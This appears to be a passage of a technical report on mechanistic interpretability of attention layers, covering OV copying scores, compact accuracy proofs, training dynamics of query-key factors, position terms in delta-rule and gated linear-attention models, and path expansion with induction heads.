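They therefore summarised copying with a number computed from the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a weighted combination of tokens that raises the scores of that same combination. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives 1 if all of them are positive and about 0 for a random matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their model were clearly copying, which agreed with their inspection of individual entries.

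But positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying. Consider this OV table for two tokens, with one column for each source and one row for each candidate:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the highest possible copying score, even though the first token lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own scores, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own scores on average. In Adhikari's model, the head that adds the two names has a copying score of 1, and the head that subtracts the repeated name still has a score of 0.55. Elhage and colleagues still used the measure, but as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

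In linear attention, multiplying both the query-key and output-value products by −1 leaves the model unchanged but turns a copying score of 1 into −1. We therefore can't determine from the eigenvalues of an OV circuit whether a head copies unless we also know the signs of its attention scores. The entries $T(a,b,a)$, which give a token's effect on its own score for a given current token, avoid this problem.

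Heads also do things other than copying and single skip-trigrams. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that attention features in larger language models range continuously from those that need one OV dimension, as a skip-trigram does, to those that copy large amounts of information through many. They had looked for a split between the two kinds.

### Proving accuracy from the products

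If the QK and OV tables describe a model correctly, we should be able to use them to predict how it performs on inputs nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer, single-head softmax models to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

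In the QK table, the attention score barely depends on the current integer and rises steadily with the size of the source integer, so each integer gets about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller one. In the OV table, almost every integer raises its own logit more than any other logit. The model therefore attends mostly to the largest integer and outputs it.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof is a computation on a model's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the bigram term are treated separately, a proof only has to check inputs with at most three different integers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about 34 million operations and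 guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Even shorter proofs rely on more details of the explanation, and one of them takes about 2 million operations and guarantees 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues found a simple structure in the product of the query and key weights that they could not recover from the factors without multiplying them. The QK table is almost a rank-one matrix, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next. Replacing it with a low-rank approximation lowered the guarantee only from 70.2% to 67.5%. When they approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, each error was small, but a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

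Even in these toy models, Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV table and had to compute it in full. They expect compounding errors to become a problem again in larger models, where products also span layers.

### Training acts on the factors

A trained model's predictions depend only on the products, but gradient descent changes the factors, and the way a product splits into factors affects how it learns. Suppose the query and key matrices are single numbers $q$ and $k$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to their product. The derivatives with respect to $q$ and $k$ are then $gk$ and $gq$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the product by approximately

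$$-\eta\, g\, (q^2 + k^2)$$

The bracket is 2 when $q = k = 1$ and about 100 when $q = 10$ and $k = 0.1$, so the product changes about 50 times as fast in the second case, even though it equals 1 in both. This difference also affects methods that use gradients to measure the importance of weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines how far we can trust gradients when equivalent weights give different ones.

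If the steps are very small, the difference $q^2 - k^2$ stays constant throughout training. Nguyen and Montúfar proved the corresponding result for matrices: training by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, conserves

$$W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_V W_V^\top - W_O^\top W_O$$

An initial imbalance between the factors therefore lasts, even though it doesn't affect what the initial model computes. When a language model was trained with ordinary step sizes, these quantities stayed roughly constant for a while, but some drifted later.

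Theorists often simplify attention by training the QK product as a single matrix, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) still does. To find out what this leaves out, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, compared the two versions in a one-layer linear-attention model. Each input contained pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ that followed a linear rule $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, with a new $w$ for every input, and the model had to predict $y$ for one more vector $x_q$. With merged matrices $U_h$, and with separate vectors $k_h$ and $q_h$ in the simplest case of one-entry keys, the predictions are

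$$\hat{y}_{\text{merged}} = \sum_h v_h\, \beta^\top U_h\, x_q, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{separate}} = \sum_h v_h\, \beta^\top k_h\, q_h^\top x_q$$

where $\beta$ is the average of $y_n x_n$ over the pairs and $v_h$ is a single value weight.

Starting from small weights, the merged model made no progress for a while, and then its loss fell in one abrupt drop. With four-entry inputs, the separate model's loss fell in four drops with plateaus between them. At each drop, one head learned to use one more direction of the input, beginning with the direction in which the inputs varied most. The time to learn a direction scales with the inverse square of the variance along it, so with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first.

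Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the points where training can stall. If points that compute the same function are counted as one, the merged model has two, one where all weights are zero and one at the solution. The separate model has $2^D$ for inputs with $D$ entries, one for each set of directions it might have learned. With four entries there are 16, and training from small weights visits five of them. Both models eventually reach the same solution.

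The query-key and output-value weights also affect each other during training. When Zhang and colleagues gave each head longer keys, and therefore several pairs of key and query vectors, some of the plateaus became short or disappeared. All the pairs in a head share one value weight, so once that weight has grown for the first pair, it enlarges the gradients of the others and they learn faster. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) gave the query-key and output-value weights different learning rates. Faster learning in the query-key weights concentrated attention on fewer positions.

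It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. Softmax versions of Zhang and colleagues' two models showed the same contrast between one drop in loss and several. But larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest, the loss fell smoothly in both linear versions. The optimiser also matters. Muon is an optimiser that makes updates equally large in all directions of a weight matrix, and according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a similar method learns all the heads at the same time.

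With little data, whether the weights are merged or kept separate can also change what the model learns. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared the two versions in linear attention on in-context learning. With plenty of training examples, both reached similar solutions. With fewer examples than the square of the input dimension, the version with separate query and key matrices made smaller errors on new inputs.

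## What becomes of the position terms when the memory decays or is overwritten?

The linear layers in current models let old contents of the state fade, overwrite them, or do both. The score is still an exact sum over positions, but each term also depends on the tokens after its position.

### Why a plain state gets crowded

Reading a plain state with the key of position $j$ returns

$$S_t k_j = |k_j|^2\, v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

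The first part is the stored value and the rest is interference. If the keys are random vectors of length 1 with $d$ entries, and the values are random vectors of equal length, the interference from $n$ other positions is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times as long as the stored value. With 128-entry keys, the interference is about as long as the stored value after 128 other positions and three times as long after 1,152.

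Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, treat storage as a regression problem, in which the state should map every key to its value with the smallest squared error. If the keys span the whole space, the solution is the plain linear-attention state multiplied by the inverse of $\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, a matrix that captures how the keys overlap. Plain linear attention omits this factor, and Wang and colleagues attribute its weak performance to the omission. In the first example of this report, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and values $(0,2)$ and $(4,0)$, the factor repairs the state completely:

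$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns exactly $(0,2)$ for the first key and $(4,0)$ for the second. Most models use cheaper repairs.

### Decay gates and the delta rule

A decay gate multiplies the whole state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each write. The model computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token. Mamba-2 uses this update:

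$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Each position term keeps its two factors and gains a third, the product of all the gates since that position. If the gate were always 0.99, a term would halve after 69 tokens. Each new gate shrinks all older terms by the same proportion, whether or not they are still useful.

The delta rule is more selective. It dates from 1960, and Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention. The head first reads what the state already returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

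$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ also comes from the current token and lies between 0 and 1. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the updated state returns exactly $v_t$ for $k_t$. If the state already returned $v_t$ before the update, the update changes nothing, whereas plain linear attention would add the value again. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12 |S k_t - v_t|^2$, so the delta rule works on the regression problem one token at a time.

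Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combine the two repairs in Gated DeltaNet. With $I$ for the identity matrix, its update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models with 1.3 billion parameters were asked to recall one item from a long text.

| Task | DeltaNet (delta rule only) | Mamba-2 (decay only) | Gated DeltaNet |
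|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive text, 8K tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays, 4K tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |

DeltaNet retains the passkey in repetitive text because there is little else to store, while in Mamba-2 the passkey fades. Essays continually introduce new information, which DeltaNet has no quick way to erase.

In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) isolated the delta rule's contribution in a newer layer by replacing the correction with a plain additive write and keeping the gates. Accuracy at recalling a long random code from a 2K-token text fell from 89.8% to 72.1%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 15.90 to 16.28 on Wikipedia text.

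### Each position still has its own term

To find the position terms, write $A_j = \alpha_j (I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)$ for what step $j$ does to the old state. The update becomes $S_t = S_{t-1} A_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, and substituting it into itself gives

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} \beta_i\, v_i\, k_i^\top A_{i+1} A_{i+2} \cdots A_t$$

The term of position $i$ in the score of a candidate $c$ is therefore

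$$\underbrace{\beta_i\, k_i^\top A_{i+1} \cdots A_t\, q_t}_{\text{attention weight}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{u_c \cdot W_O v_i}_{\text{value effect}}$$

The value effect is the same as before. The attention weight no longer equals the attention score $q_t \cdot k_i$, because the weight also depends on the key and gates of every later token.

Suppose two positions have the same key $k$, of length 1, and the second has $\beta = 1$. Then $k^\top (I - k k^\top) = k^\top - k^\top = 0$, so the first position's weight is zero for every later query. Plain linear attention would add both values. If the second position had $\beta = 0.5$, the first would keep half its weight.

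Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, derived these weights for DeltaNet and suggested that they could be useful for interpretability. They did not use them for training, because computing the full table of weights takes time proportional to the cube of the text's length. For a single query it is much cheaper to work backwards from the current token. Start with $r_t = q_t$ and repeat

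$$a_{t,i} = \beta_i\,(k_i \cdot r_i), \qquad r_{i-1} = A_i\, r_i$$

The vector $r_i$ is what remains of the query once all the tokens after position $i$ have acted on it. With 128-entry keys, each step takes a few hundred multiplications.

The earlier example with three positions had the query $(1,2)$, the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and value effects of 3, −1 and 2. We now apply the delta rule to it without decay, using write strengths of 1, 1 and ½. The third key has a squared length of 2, so a strength of ½ is enough to overwrite completely. Working backwards, we get $r_3 = (1,2)$, $r_2 = (1.5, 1.5)$ and $r_1 = (1.5, 0)$.

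| Position | Plain weight | Plain term | Delta-rule weight | Delta-rule term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | | −1 | | 2 |

The write at position 3 increased the term of position 1, so overwriting does not always shrink earlier terms. But with unit-length keys and queries, no weight can exceed 1 in absolute value, because no $A_j$ can lengthen a vector. If position 3 also had a decay gate of 0.8, the first two terms would shrink to 3.6 and −1.2, and the total would be 1.4.

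The same formula covers the other common layers, with a different $A_j$ for each. In the table, $D_j$ is a diagonal matrix with a separate decay for each key channel, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Layer | What a step does to the old state, $A_j$ | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $I$ | $v_j k_j^\top$ |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_j I$ | $v_j k_j^\top$ |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top$ | $\beta_j v_j k_j^\top$ |
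| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_j (I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)$ | $\beta_j v_j k_j^\top$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $D_j (I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top)$ | $\beta_j v_j k_j^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $D_j (I - (b_j \odot k_j) k_j^\top)$ | $(w_j \odot v_j) k_j^\top$ |

Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces the single write strength with two vectors, $b_j$ for erasing and $w_j$ for writing. Its matrices $A_j$ are not symmetric, but the backward calculation works the same way.

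### A second exact split

The delta rule also allows another way to divide the same score. In the DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues define a pseudo-value $u_i = \beta_i (v_i - S_{i-1} k_i)$, which is what the head actually adds to the state at position $i$. Without decay, the state is $\sum_i u_i k_i^\top$, as in plain linear attention with $u_i$ in place of $v_i$. The attention weights are again the ordinary attention scores, but each pseudo-value depends on the earlier positions.

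In the example, the pseudo-values have effects of 3, −1 and −1 on $c$. Multiplying these by the attention scores 1, 2 and −1 gives terms of 3, −2 and 1, which add up to the correct total of 2. Position 3 now contributes 1 instead of −1. Before position 3, the state already returned an effect of 4 for its key, so storing an effect of 2 meant reducing it. Because the query has a negative attention score with that key, the reduction raised the total from 1 to 2.

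Both splits are exact, so we cannot use exactness to decide whether position 3 helped or hurt the candidate. The split by original values assigns each value to the position it came from, which makes it suitable for tracing where an output's content originated. The split by pseudo-values is suitable for examining how a particular write changed the state.

### Keys also meet keys

For the position just before the current one, the attention weight contains only one factor $A_t$, and we can multiply it out:

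$$a_{t,t-1} = \beta_{t-1}\,\alpha_t \Big( k_{t-1}\cdot q_t \;-\; \beta_t\,(k_{t-1} \cdot k_t)(k_t \cdot q_t) \Big)$$

The first product in the bracket is the usual attention score, which comes from the QK circuit. The second contains $k_{t-1} \cdot k_t = x_{t-1}^\top (W_K^\top W_K)\, x_t$, which introduces a new product of parameters, $W_K^\top W_K$. This product determines which tokens overwrite which others, so in a delta-rule layer we need to study the query-key, key-key and output-value products together.

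The key-key product can give weight to a position whose key is orthogonal to the query. Suppose $k_1 = (1,0)$, $q = (0,1)$, and the current key is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. With both write strengths at 1 and no decay, position 1 gets a weight of −0.5. The current token clears the state along its own key, which removes part of $v_1$ and leaves $-0.5\,v_1$ in the direction of the query.

The number of products doubles with each additional token in between. A position followed by ten others has 1,024 products, one for each chain of keys that leads from it to the query. The backward calculation adds them all without listing them.

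Key-key products also limit how the weights can change without changing the model's output. In plain linear attention, the output stays the same if any invertible matrix transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys. Nazari and Rusch proved that Gated DeltaNet's output stays the same if an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, transforms both queries and keys. A general invertible matrix breaks the form of the update. For 128-entry keys, the restriction to orthogonal matrices reduces the free dimensions from 16,384 to 8,128.

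### What real layers add

The formulas so far treat queries, keys and values as fixed linear functions of the residual stream. In the Gated DeltaNet layer that Yang and colleagues describe, several other operations intervene:

- A short convolution mixes each position's query, key and value with those of a few preceding positions. A value may therefore contain information from several neighbouring tokens. Rotations of the key channels no longer leave the model unchanged either, because each channel has its own convolution filter.
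- An activation function, the SiLU, then multiplies every entry by its own sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1.
- The layer divides each query and key by its length.
- After reading the state, it normalises the head's output and multiplies each entry by an output gate that depends on the current token.

The state is still a sum over positions. If we record the keys, values and gates on a run, the unrolled formula reproduces the head's readout exactly. To extend the sum to the next-token score, we also have to record the divisor and output gate at the current position and treat them as constants. The value effect then also depends on the current token, because the output gate rescales the entries of every value.

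However, the position terms now describe one run at a time, because we can no longer replace the recorded numbers with fixed tables of tokens as we could in a one-layer plain model. A fixed matrix can't give the attention score because of the activation and the division by length, and the weight also depends on all the tokens in between.

### Hidden attention in Mamba, Griffin and RWKV

Researchers had already unrolled recurrent layers in this way before delta-rule models became common. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did so for Mamba, whose state decays but has no delta rule. Mamba handles each channel separately. The input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ of a channel are single numbers, and its state $h_t$ is a vector:

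$$h_t = D_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of decays, and $D_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input. Substituting the first equation into itself and then into the second gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big(C_t\, D_{j+1} \cdots D_t\, B_j\big)\, x_j$$

The number in brackets is the hidden attention weight of position $j$. $C_t$ acts as the query, $B_j$ as the key and $x_j$ as the value. Every channel has its own table of weights, so each layer has many tables. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision model with 384 channels per layer to a softmax counterpart with 3 heads.

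Their weights cover only the recurrence and leave out the convolution, activation and gate around it. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included these parts by writing each as a matrix that acts on the sequence of positions. The output of a Mamba block is then $Hx$, apart from linear maps that do not mix positions, with

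$$H = G\, \hat\alpha\, Z\, M$$

From right to left, $M$ applies the convolution and has the filter's weights in each row. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation's recorded sigmoids, $\hat\alpha$ contains the hidden attention weights, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix containing the gate. Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal matrix for its normalisation.

Griffin, a model family from Google DeepMind, fits the same scheme. Its recurrence multiplies the old state by a decay $a_t$ and the new input by $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$ and an input gate $i_t$, so the hidden weight of position $j$ is $a_{j+1}\cdots a_t\,\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\;i_j$. A convolution matrix and a gate matrix again surround the recurrence. In the version of RWKV that Zimerman and colleagues analysed, a position's weight grows exponentially with its key and shrinks with distance. All the weights share a denominator, so the terms depend on each other,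 as in softmax attention.

Zimerman and colleagues tested the fuller matrices by using them in existing methods for ranking the parts of an image by relevance. They then masked pixels in ImageNet pictures according to these rankings and measured a vision Mamba's accuracy. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, average accuracy was 11.4% with the full matrix and 16.6% with the recurrence alone (lower is better). When they masked the least relevant first, it was 51.3% with the full matrix and 39.6% with the recurrence alone (higher is better). In language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the full matrix improved results by about 2% on one measure and 10% or more on another.

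They also left out one component at a time and scored the relevance maps by their percentage overlap with human-drawn outlines of the objects in the pictures.

| Components included | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5 |
| All except the activation | 62.4 |
| All except the gate | 55.8 |
| All except the convolution | 50.6 |
| Recurrence only | 53.2 |

The convolution matters most. Adding the gate and activation without it gives worse results than using the recurrence alone. This test is weaker evidence than the masking, since a model may rely on pixels outside the object.

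These studies predate the spread of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Mamba's decay matrices are diagonal, so each channel of the state can only fade. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that the delta rule's matrices are not diagonal, so one key channel can affect another. Newer methods must also account for this interaction, including *DeltaTrace*, which passes contributions backward through Gated DeltaNet's memory updates and gates.

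### How much of the state models use

Trained models appear to use only part of their states. Nazari and Rusch measure this with the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{er}(S) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the amounts by which the matrix stretches its main directions. The plain state in the first example, with rows $(4,4)$ and $(2,0)$, has rank 2, but its singular values are about 5.84 and 1.37. Its effective rank is therefore only 1.05, because one direction dominates.

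A low effective rank makes reading from the state less reliable. Nazari and Rusch proved that if a state has full rank but its effective rank is a fraction $u$ of the maximum, a small relative error in the query can grow by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{u}$ in the worst case. When $u = 0.01$, the factor is at least 10.

Low effective rank may also affect the position terms. If the keys cluster in a few directions, their dot products are large and each new write changes many earlier terms. But low effective rank alone does not show that the keys cluster, since a few very large values could dominate the state even if the keys were well spread.

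Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key and query channels from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, then briefly fine-tuned it. Their best method lowered average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 59.4% to 58.3%. Removing channels at random lowered it only slightly more, to 57.8%.

Recall suffered much more. Removing half the channels with a method that tries to preserve the state's rank lowered the same model's score on finding items in 4K-token texts from 81.3% to 61.9%. Recall therefore needs capacity that looks spare in ordinary prediction. However, Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid, still scored 100% after the same reduction in its linear layers.

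## How do the terms multiply when layers are stacked?

In a one-layer model, every query, key and value comes directly from a token's embedding. In a deeper model, they also contain the outputs of earlier heads, so each factor of a position term is itself a sum.

### Multiplying out two layers

Take a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and write $W_{QK}^h$ and $W_{OV}^h$ for a head's query-key and output-value products. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is

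$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{m \le i} a^h_{i,m}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_m$$

where $h$ runs over the first-layer heads. The second layer, with heads $g$, reads $x'$ instead of $x$:

$$s_c = u_c \cdot \Big(x'_t + \sum_g \sum_{i \le t} a^g_{t,i}\, W_{OV}^g\, x'_i\Big)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\begin{aligned} s_c = {} & u_c \cdot x_t \\ & + \sum_h \sum_m a^h_{t,m}\; u_c \cdot W_{OV}^h x_m \;+\; \sum_g \sum_i a^g_{t,i}\; u_c \cdot W_{OV}^g x_i \\ & + \sum_{g,h} \sum_m \Big(\sum_{m \le i \le t} a^g_{t,i}\, a^h_{i,m}\Big)\; u_c \cdot W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h x_m \end{aligned}$$

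Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because every term follows one path from an input token to the output. The first line is the direct path, which skips both layers. Each path in the second line goes through one head and skips the other layer. In the last line, a first-layer head moves information from position $m$ to position $i$, and a second-layer head moves it on to the current position. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product $A^g A^h$ of the two heads' patterns, and its output-value product is $W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^h$. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had derived the same sum earlier in 2021, in *Attention is not all you need*.

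A virtual head can attend to positions that neither of its component heads attends to. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

In linear attention, the routes inside a virtual head can cancel. Suppose a second-layer head at position 3 has attention weights of 0, 2 and −1 on positions 1, 2 and 3, and a first-layer head's weight on position 1 is 1 at position 2 and 2 at position 3. The virtual head's weight on position 1 is then $2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 2 = 0$, although information from position 1 travels along both routes. Softmax attention weights are positive, so the routes cannot cancel in this way.

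The one-layer formula still holds for the second layer by itself, but it counts everything in $x'_i$ as position $i$'s contribution, including what first-layer heads moved there from other positions. Path expansion traces those parts back to the tokens they came from.

### Three kinds of composition

A virtual head arises when a later head reads an earlier head's output through its value matrix, which is V-composition. The later head also has a query and a key matrix, and reading an earlier output through these is Q-composition and K-composition. Both change where the later head attends. To see how, expand the attention score of a second-layer head:

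$$\begin{aligned} x_t'^{\top} W_{QK}^g\, x'_i = {} & x_t^\top W_{QK}^g\, x_i \\ & + \sum_h \sum_m a^h_{t,m}\; x_m^\top W_{OV}^{h\top} W_{QK}^g\, x_i && \text{(Q-composition)} \\ & + \sum_h \sum_m a^h_{i,m}\; x_t^\top W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^h\, x_m && \text{(K-composition)} \\ & + \text{terms with both} \end{aligned}$$

The first term compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. With Q-composition, the head compares the token at position $i$ with information that an earlier head moved to the current position. With K-composition, it compares the current token with information that an earlier head moved to position $i$. The parameter groups are now products of four matrices, since $W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^h$ contains the later head's query and key matrices and the earlier head's output and value matrices.

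In softmax attention the expansion has to stop here, because the attention scores go through an exponential and a shared denominator, and neither splits into a sum. We therefore have one sum for the next-token score, in which the attention weights are recorded numbers, and a separate sum for each attention score.

### One polynomial

In plain linear attention the weight is the attention score, so we can substitute one sum into the other. All three kinds of composition then appear in a single expression for the next-token score.

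*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) writes a layer as

$$\sum_h V_h Z\,\big(Z^\top Q_h Z\big)$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the inputs at all positions, $V_h$ is a merged value matrix and $Q_h$ a merged key-query matrix. The input $Z$ appears three times, as value, key and query, so the layer is a cubic polynomial in its input. If the inputs are already polynomials of degree $d$, the outputs have a degree of at most $3d$. After $L$ layers, the next-token score is a polynomial in the embeddings of degree up to $3^L$.

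The smallest example has one position, one head per layer, vectors with a single entry and weights all equal to 1. Each layer then turns $x$ into $x + x^3$, and two layers give

$$(x + x^3) + (x + x^3)^3 = x + 2x^3 + 3x^5 + 3x^7 + x^9$$

The $x$ term is the direct path, and each head alone contributes one $x^3$ term. There is one $x^5$ term each for Q-, K- and V-composition. In the three $x^7$ terms, two of the second head's three inputs come from the first head, and in the $x^9$ term all three do. If we record the attention weights and treat them as constants (a frozen attention pattern), only four of these ten terms remain: the direct path, the two single heads and the virtual head.

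With 12 heads per layer, a second-layer head has 13 sources for its query (the embedding and the 12 first-layer heads). Its key and value each have the same 13 sources, which gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ combinations. With frozen attention patterns, only the value's source matters, which leaves 13 terms. The table counts the terms for the whole model, without counting positions separately.

| Layers | Terms, patterns frozen | Terms, scores multiplied out | Highest degree |
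|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 169 | 26,377 | 9 |
| 3 | 2,197 | about 220 trillion | 27 |

Once we multiply out the scores, each term is a tree rather than a single path, because each head in it has three branches. A term with $n$ heads, counting repeats, contains $2n + 1$ embeddings.

The degree $3^L$ is an upper bound, and how close a model comes to it depends on which of each head's inputs have passed through earlier heads. If the queries and keys read only the original embeddings and only the values read the output of earlier layers, each layer adds 2 to the degree instead of tripling it. Studies of in-context regression have found both fast and slow growth. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) constructs models whose layers keep transforming the input features, and the output's degree in the inputs' covariance matrix grows as $3^L$. In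 the masked linear-attention model of *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), the degree in the covariance is at most $L$.

The ceiling also limits what a shallow model can compute. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out one step of an algorithm for finding cause-and-effect graphs. The step requires high powers of a matrix. An unnormalised head can square a matrix $S$ if its query and value both read $S$ and its key reads the identity matrix, so repeated squaring reaches high powers in few layers. Their layers also contain a feedforward part that can double the degree, so one layer multiplies the degree by at most 6. They used this to prove that a model for graphs of up to 1,024 variables needs at least 9 layers to carry out the full step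 exactly, though their own construction uses 28.

In delta-rule layers, the degree also depends on the text, because each token between a position and the current one can add two more copies of its own key to that position's term. The length normalisation and activations in real layers are not polynomials.

### A sum over compositions that fails

It is tempting to expand a whole transformer in the same way, MLPs included. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The residual expansion*, proposed the formula

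$$T(x) = x + \sum_i C_i(x) + \sum_{j<i} C_i(C_j(x)) + \dots$$

where each $C_i$ is an attention head or an MLP. Joseph Miller objected in a comment that an MLP applied to a sum does not equal the sum of its results on the parts, and that the same is true of attention. The author agreed and added a correction to the post saying that the mathematics was wrong.

The post's formula also fails for linear attention, which is linear in the values when the queries and keys are held fixed, but not in the residual stream from which all three are computed. For two stacked layers that each turn $x$ into $x + x^3$, the formula gives $x + 2x^3 + x^9$ and omits $3x^5 + 3x^7$. At $x = 1$ it gives 4 instead of 10. If the attention patterns are held fixed, each head is a linear function of the stream, and the formula is exact for attention-only models.

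Miller described two views that remain valid for any transformer. The first separates all the routes from input to output, like the branches of a tree, without treating the output as the sum of their separate effects. The second uses only the fact that the residual stream at any point is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extend the full expansion to nonlinear blocks. They approximate each block by Taylor polynomials around the separate paths that enter it, which gives $2^L$ paths for $L$ blocks, and keep the error as an explicit remainder. The remainder is zero for purely linear blocks, but in general it may not vanish even with polynomials of very high order, so they present the result as a way of rewriting a model rather than approximating it. In their experiments, the logits from the paths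 alone sometimes pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's logits.

### The induction head, factor by factor

The best-known use of composition is the induction head. After text of the form "A B ... A", it raises the score of B, the token that followed A last time. Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer models used composition mainly for this purpose.

One layer that reads only token embeddings cannot use an earlier "A B" to predict B when A recurs, because the embedding of B has no information about the A before it. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head $p$ in the first layer attends from B to A and writes a copy of A into the residual stream at B's position. The induction head $g$ in the second layer computes its key for that position partly from this copy. When A occurs again, the query at its new position matches this key, and the head's output-value product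 copies B into the prediction.

Let the first A be at position 1 and B at position 2, and write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for their embeddings. The term for B's score is

$$\underbrace{a^p_{2,1}}_{\text{previous token}} \cdot\; \underbrace{e_A^\top W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^p\, e_A}_{\text{match}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{u_B^\top W_{OV}^g\, e_B}_{\text{copy}}$$

The query comes directly from the embedding of the second A, and the value directly from the embedding of B. Only the key passes through the previous-token head, so this is K-composition. In linear attention the weight $a^p_{2,1}$ is a product of a query and a key, so the whole term is one of the fifth-degree terms.

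Suppose the three factors are 1, 2 and 3, so the term adds 6 to the score of B. If we freeze the attention patterns, the same contribution appears as a single-head path from B, with an attention weight of 2 and a value effect of 3. The formula no longer includes the first A, although the attention weight would be zero without it. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looks only at an induction head's attention pattern would miss the previous-token head it relies on.

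An induction head without a softmax also counts how many times B has followed A. Each occurrence adds the same term to B's score, so three occurrences raise it by 18. If A is new, all the matches can be zero, and the head then adds nothing. The softmax induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attend to the first token of the text when A is new. Those softmax heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, so they do not depend on which tokens usually follow each other.

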